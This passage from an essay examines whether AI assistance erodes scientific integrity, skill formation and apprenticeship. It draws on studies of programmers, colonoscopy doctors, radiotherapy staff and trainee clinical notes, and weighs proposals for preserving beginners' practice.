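Avasthi (2026), in a blog post organised and drafted with Claude, objects that the limit of two papers a month ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a researcher can use up the month's allowance without publishing anything. Avasthi argues that fast work with AI is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. The messages that Liao and colleagues studied partly support this, but they also show that people don't always choose the questions on their own.

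The limit mainly protects the moderators. Submissions kept growing, and Times Higher Education reported in November that they had reached a record 42,152 in October. The limit also doesn't make anyone work slowly, since a researcher can produce two papers in an afternoon and spend the rest of the month on something else. But someone who can submit only two papers has a reason to ask which two are worth other people's attention. When writing was slow, everyone had to ask that.

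### Honesty, openness and patience

Scientists have usually taught these values informally. In a 1974 address to Caltech's graduates, the physicist Richard Feynman described a kind of scientific integrity that requires reporting everything that might make your own result wrong. He said he knew of no course that taught it, and that teachers just hoped students had picked it up "by osmosis". Students have reason to learn it when they do experiments, because a result that depends on wishful thinking tends to fail when someone repeats the work. They also learn patience, because they have to wait for a culture that takes three weeks to grow. Openness matters because others cannot repeat an experiment without knowing exactly how it was done.

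Proof-checking software may make mathematics more reliable while giving students less practice in honesty. MacIntyre argued that a practice needs honest members, and mathematics has needed people who admit their mistakes because readers could not catch every error. When a computer checks every step, a false proof fails whether or not its author is honest. On the other hand, a student whose proof Lean rejects twenty times in an evening learns about mistakes much faster than Thurston did.

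The evidence on how people have behaved so far is mixed. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which is how mathematicians are supposed to treat mistakes. Madore complains that AI companies do not disclose all the problems they attempted, and without the failures nobody can judge the successes. However, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so some of this information is public. The outside experts who accepted OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory also found that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

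Some mathematicians have started to disclose whether and how they used AI in their writing. Sadhukhan's essay begins by stating that ChatGPT helped draft it. Slijepcevic posted the whole conversation with Claude that went into the letter to young mathematicians, and Madore noted that the only machine help with the email was Google Translate. These few blog posts can't show how common such disclosure is. Reporting one's methods is an old value in science, but these mathematicians very quickly began applying it to a tool that their own teachers never had to disclose.

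Patient scientists with faster tools would also write more papers, so the doubling of submissions doesn't show that scientists are losing patience. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, and did so more often when a request needed greater expertise. This suggests some care, but doesn't show how carefully scientists worked before. To find out whether the values themselves are changing, researchers could follow students who train with and without AI, give them results containing an error that nobody else is likely to notice, and see who reports it.

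## Apprenticeship in occupations where AI does the beginner's work

Most apprentices learn by doing work that somebody needs, whereas a university can keep setting problems that machines have already solved, because nobody needs the students' answers. A junior programmer fixes small faults in a product that customers use, and a newly qualified doctor writes notes that other doctors will read. If AI does this work more cheaply, an employer who still gives it to beginners is in effect paying for their training, and the beginners may leave once they are good at the job. Employers could therefore stop taking beginners in an occupation that still needs experts.

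### What newcomers learn besides the skill

In *Talking about Machines*, the anthropologist Julian Orr describes the work of technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. In the best-known episode, a machine's error codes did not match its real fault, so the company's repair instructions did not help the technician. A more senior specialist was baffled too. They could have replaced the machine, but that would have meant admitting defeat in front of the customer. Instead they kept testing it and told each other stories about similar failures until they had an explanation that fitted. Technicians then retold such stories to their colleagues.

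A newcomer who hears a story like this learns about an unusual fault, and also that good technicians find out why a machine failed. If an AI assistant had named the fault at once, it would have saved both of them time, but they would have had no story to tell. Standards could pass to a beginner through such stories. But Orr recorded how experienced technicians talked, not what newcomers cared about before and after they joined, so we can't tell from this episode whether that happened.

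In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (AI & Society, 2025), Ferdman argues that a good mentor passes on the value of a skill as well as its mechanics. As the two work together, the learner gradually adopts that value as their own. Someone who has learned only a shallow version of a skill cannot appreciate mastery, and so has little reason to pursue it. If enough people are in this position, a society may stop caring whether anyone achieves mastery.

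This is close to MacIntyre's view of internal goods, but Ferdman adds a way for the loss to cause further loss. The argument is conceptual, though, and allows for exceptions. Ferdman thinks people could come to share a value without ever meeting in person, but that it would be much harder.

### Learning with an assistant at hand

Researchers have tested the effect of AI on skill much more directly than its effect on values. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to write two short programs with or without an AI assistant. The programs used Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of the developers knew. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The assisted group finished only about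 two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent on the quiz. Four who handed over all the coding averaged 39 percent. Another four, who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors, averaged 24 percent and were the slowest. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have asked better questions. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to programming, although Anthropic, which makes coding assistants and employs Tamkin, described the participants as mostly junior.

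Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also give up sooner after using AI. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

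Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without understanding fractions. In the second experiment they checked everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, was no longer statistically significant. Both effects appeared again in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where people who had used the assistant answered 76 percent of questions correctly, against 89 percent for the others, and skipped 8 percent, against 1 percent.

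In the second experiment, 61 percent of people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They did worse than people who had worked alone, while those who had asked for hints did about as well. As in the programming study, people had chosen how to use the assistant. Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes of removing the assistant, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

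Two other studies had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for AI help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when asking cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, using the records of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had reached the teams for two elite contests. The elite users may know how to practise with AI, or they might improve under almost any conditions.

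No study yet shows what is happening to beginners in general. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. AI companies have usage records for huge numbers of people, but those records show what people produce, not what they could now do alone.

### Doctors who stopped finding as much

The most discussed evidence from real work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the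 AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, includes results from a study of 19 experienced doctors. Before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients when working without it. The drop of six patients in every hundred matters because doctors can remove adenomas before they become cancer. But the study compared two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups, so a change of season or in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

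A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than adenoma detection. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before AI, 39.5 percent with it, and 36.3 percent afterwards. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before AI and after its removal were about the same. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed.

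The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. An earlier study they cite found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it. A doctor could carry that habit into the next examination and lose it some weeks after the system is removed. But hospitals that buy such a system usually keep it. The Norwegian result is also weak evidence about beginners, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

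*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms and kept it. Over three years, its doctors' detection rate in the rooms without AI did not fall. This study is the closest match to the Polish situation and found the opposite, though it comes from a single centre and the doctors were also gaining experience. Together, the colonoscopy studies show that experienced doctors can lose some skill, but not that this usually happens.

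### Fewer first jobs

All these people already had the job or the task. Displacement would be more complete if employers stopped hiring beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll records that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. The number of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in a similar way. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

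The cause is disputed. Technology companies might have cut back on junior staff even without AI, because they had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which controls for problems that affect a whole company but not for a fall in demand specifically for junior programmers. The timing also fits their explanation poorly, since few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022.

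The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked at the whole American labour market in 2025 and found no discernible disruption from AI. Both findings could be right, because young people in the most exposed occupations are a small share of all workers. AI has become much better at programming since the two studies, so neither is a good guide to hiring at the end of 2026.

If beginners are losing these jobs, the effect on an occupation's standards would take years to appear. Experienced programmers would still care about clean code, perhaps for the rest of their careers. That standard would lapse when they retired, much as navigation nearly did on Satawal when the children stopped learning it.

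### Whether people care less

People can lose a skill without losing the value behind it. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas may care just as much about finding them, and a retired joiner whose hands shake too much to cut a tight joint can still despise sloppy work. People can also keep a skill but stop caring whether they use it well. Quiz scores and detection rates don't show whether someone still cares about doing the work well.

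Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring a value when they recorded how often people gave up. But their participants earned the same whatever they answered, and had no reason to care about fractions. Someone who skips a problem after losing access to an assistant may be irritated rather than less persistent. To learn whether people had come to value persistence less, researchers would have to test whether they also gave up sooner on work that mattered to them.

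The best-known argument that technology could affect character is the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, published in 2015. Acting well takes skill as well as good intentions. A nurse who wants to be kind still has to notice that a patient is frightened and judge what to say. People acquire such skills by repeatedly facing situations that demand them and seeing how their responses turn out. If machines handle those situations instead, as robots might in some care of old people, people get less practice and may become less able to act well. Vallor also thought technology could improve moral skills if people designed it to give them more practice.

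Even this is not quite an argument about losing values, because the nurse could go on valuing kindness while becoming clumsy at it. Ferdman, however, argues that people stop valuing a capacity they have never developed far. Ferdman also argues that losing a particular skill, such as basket-weaving or coding, may do no harm if it frees people to develop others. On this view, general human capacities must not decline, including those for moral judgement, friendship and sustained effort. People can develop these in many kinds of work, so Ferdman's argument gives more reason to ask what an occupation's former apprentices do instead than to protect the occupation itself.

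Hardly anyone has tested moral deskilling. Ferdman writes that researchers have found weaker moral judgement among healthcare workers who depend on AI, but one of the three works cited for this and similar losses is the Polish colonoscopy study, which counted adenomas and did not measure moral judgement. Research on how AI affects thinking more generally is also new. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) searched for studies of harm up to August 2025. Of the 584 they found that reported data, only 21 concerned AI, and most of these relied on self-reports.

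The nearest thing to evidence on values is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of 42 doctors, physicists and other cancer staff at a hospital group that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15 percent faster. After some months, one experienced specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Others feared becoming "bystanders in their own practice".

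Approving a plan too quickly could be a lapse in care as well as in skill. But the specialist was troubled by it, which suggests they still held to the old standard. Ehsan and colleagues had no comparison group, and the staff had learned their profession before the AI arrived. A trainee who had never planned a treatment by hand might approve plans just as quickly and see nothing wrong.

### What a clinical note is for

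Doctors in training write a note after seeing a patient, and AI systems can now write it for them by listening to the conversation. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, use this example to show how an institution can come to see a task as nothing more than its product. They call it decoupling when AI produces a text without the human activity that used to produce it. This matters because people may have valued that activity for any of these reasons:

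- It gave evidence about the writer, as an essay shows a teacher what a student knows.
- It formed the writer, who learned by working out what to say.
- It was part of what the text was, as with an apology that someone else cannot write for you.

To write a patient's note, a trainee had to pull scattered information together and commit to a view of what was wrong. A supervisor could then read the note to see whether the trainee had understood. The same note also gave the hospital its record, so nobody had to decide which purpose mattered most. When AI writes the note, the hospital can still get its record, but the trainee doesn't get the practice and the supervisor can't use the note to judge the trainee's understanding. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this separation of purposes second-order decoupling, and they think it can be useful because it forces people to say what they wanted from the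 task.

They doubt that institutions will choose well. A supervisor notices at once when notes no longer show what trainees understand, but trainees may not discover for years what they failed to learn. The hospital will therefore probably fix the supervisor's problem first, perhaps by questioning trainees aloud, which shows what they understand but does not restore their practice in writing. Or it may find checking too much trouble and judge notes only by whether they are accurate and complete. The note would then be just paperwork, much as people came to want only warmth from Borgmann's stove.

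This would be a change in values, and it could happen without any doctor caring less about patients. The hospital's standard for a good note would no longer include the thinking behind it, and new trainees would learn that standard. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of a second-year trainee who handed in a flawless AI-written note and struggled to explain its reasoning. The paper distinguishes losing an ability (deskilling) from never acquiring it (never-skilling). The Polish study could detect only deskilling, because all its doctors were experienced.

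However, one trainee's experience is an anecdote, and writing notes is also a chore that keeps doctors from their patients. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) offers a sensible way to decide such cases, which is to ask what each task teaches. A task can become obsolete, as grinding grain by hand did for most people, while the judgement people gained from it is still needed. An experienced doctor probably learns little from a thousandth note about a sore throat and can let the machine write it, but a trainee may learn a lot from writing their first fifty notes.

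### Keeping beginners practising

AI can also teach. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues report that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class. How the AI is designed seems to matter more than whether people use it. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it, while a version designed to guide students without giving them answers reduced the harm.

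AI may also help beginners learn at work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, though the study included only six doctors. Calculators raised a similar worry in schools, where critics warned that they would destroy arithmetic. According to Work Shift, later research generally showed that students with regular access to calculators used a wider range of approaches to problems.

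These replies answer the worry about skill better than the worry about values. An AI tutor can explain Trio patiently at any hour, but it has never been embarrassed in front of a customer. It is unclear whether learners pick up a trade's standards from such a tutor. They might, since a good tutor can point out sloppy work every time, which a busy senior colleague rarely does.

Young people may also take up other apprenticeships. The National Student Clearinghouse, which tracks American enrolment, reported strong growth in 2023 and 2024 at community colleges that concentrate on vocational training. The cost of a university degree probably explains part of this, so it is unclear how many of these students are avoiding AI. An apprentice electrician still spends years beside someone who cares whether the wiring is neat behind the wall, where no customer will see it. If enough people move into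 such trades, they may learn honest workmanship there instead of in an office, though they would not learn how to tell a patient bad news, as junior doctors do.

The remaining reply is to keep some work for beginners on purpose. Tsim and colleagues propose sorting tasks by what the learner can already do. AI might take over some tasks and assist with others, but trainees would do the "non-negotiable" ones with a human expert, because they would miss too much learning if AI did them. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) suggest designing AI tools to leave the attempting, failing and revising to the learner. They argue that people learn through this process which problems are worth working on, and that this is a value judgement. Neither group has yet shown that its proposal works.

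Both proposals also cost money, since a beginner is slower than a machine and needs an expert's time. British craft makers already struggle with this cost, and some who want a successor cannot afford to take a trainee. A licensing body can spread the cost across a profession by requiring every trainee to do a certain number of cases unaided, so that no hospital is at a disadvantage for allowing it. Software has no such body, and a company that trains its own juniors has to compete with companies that do not.
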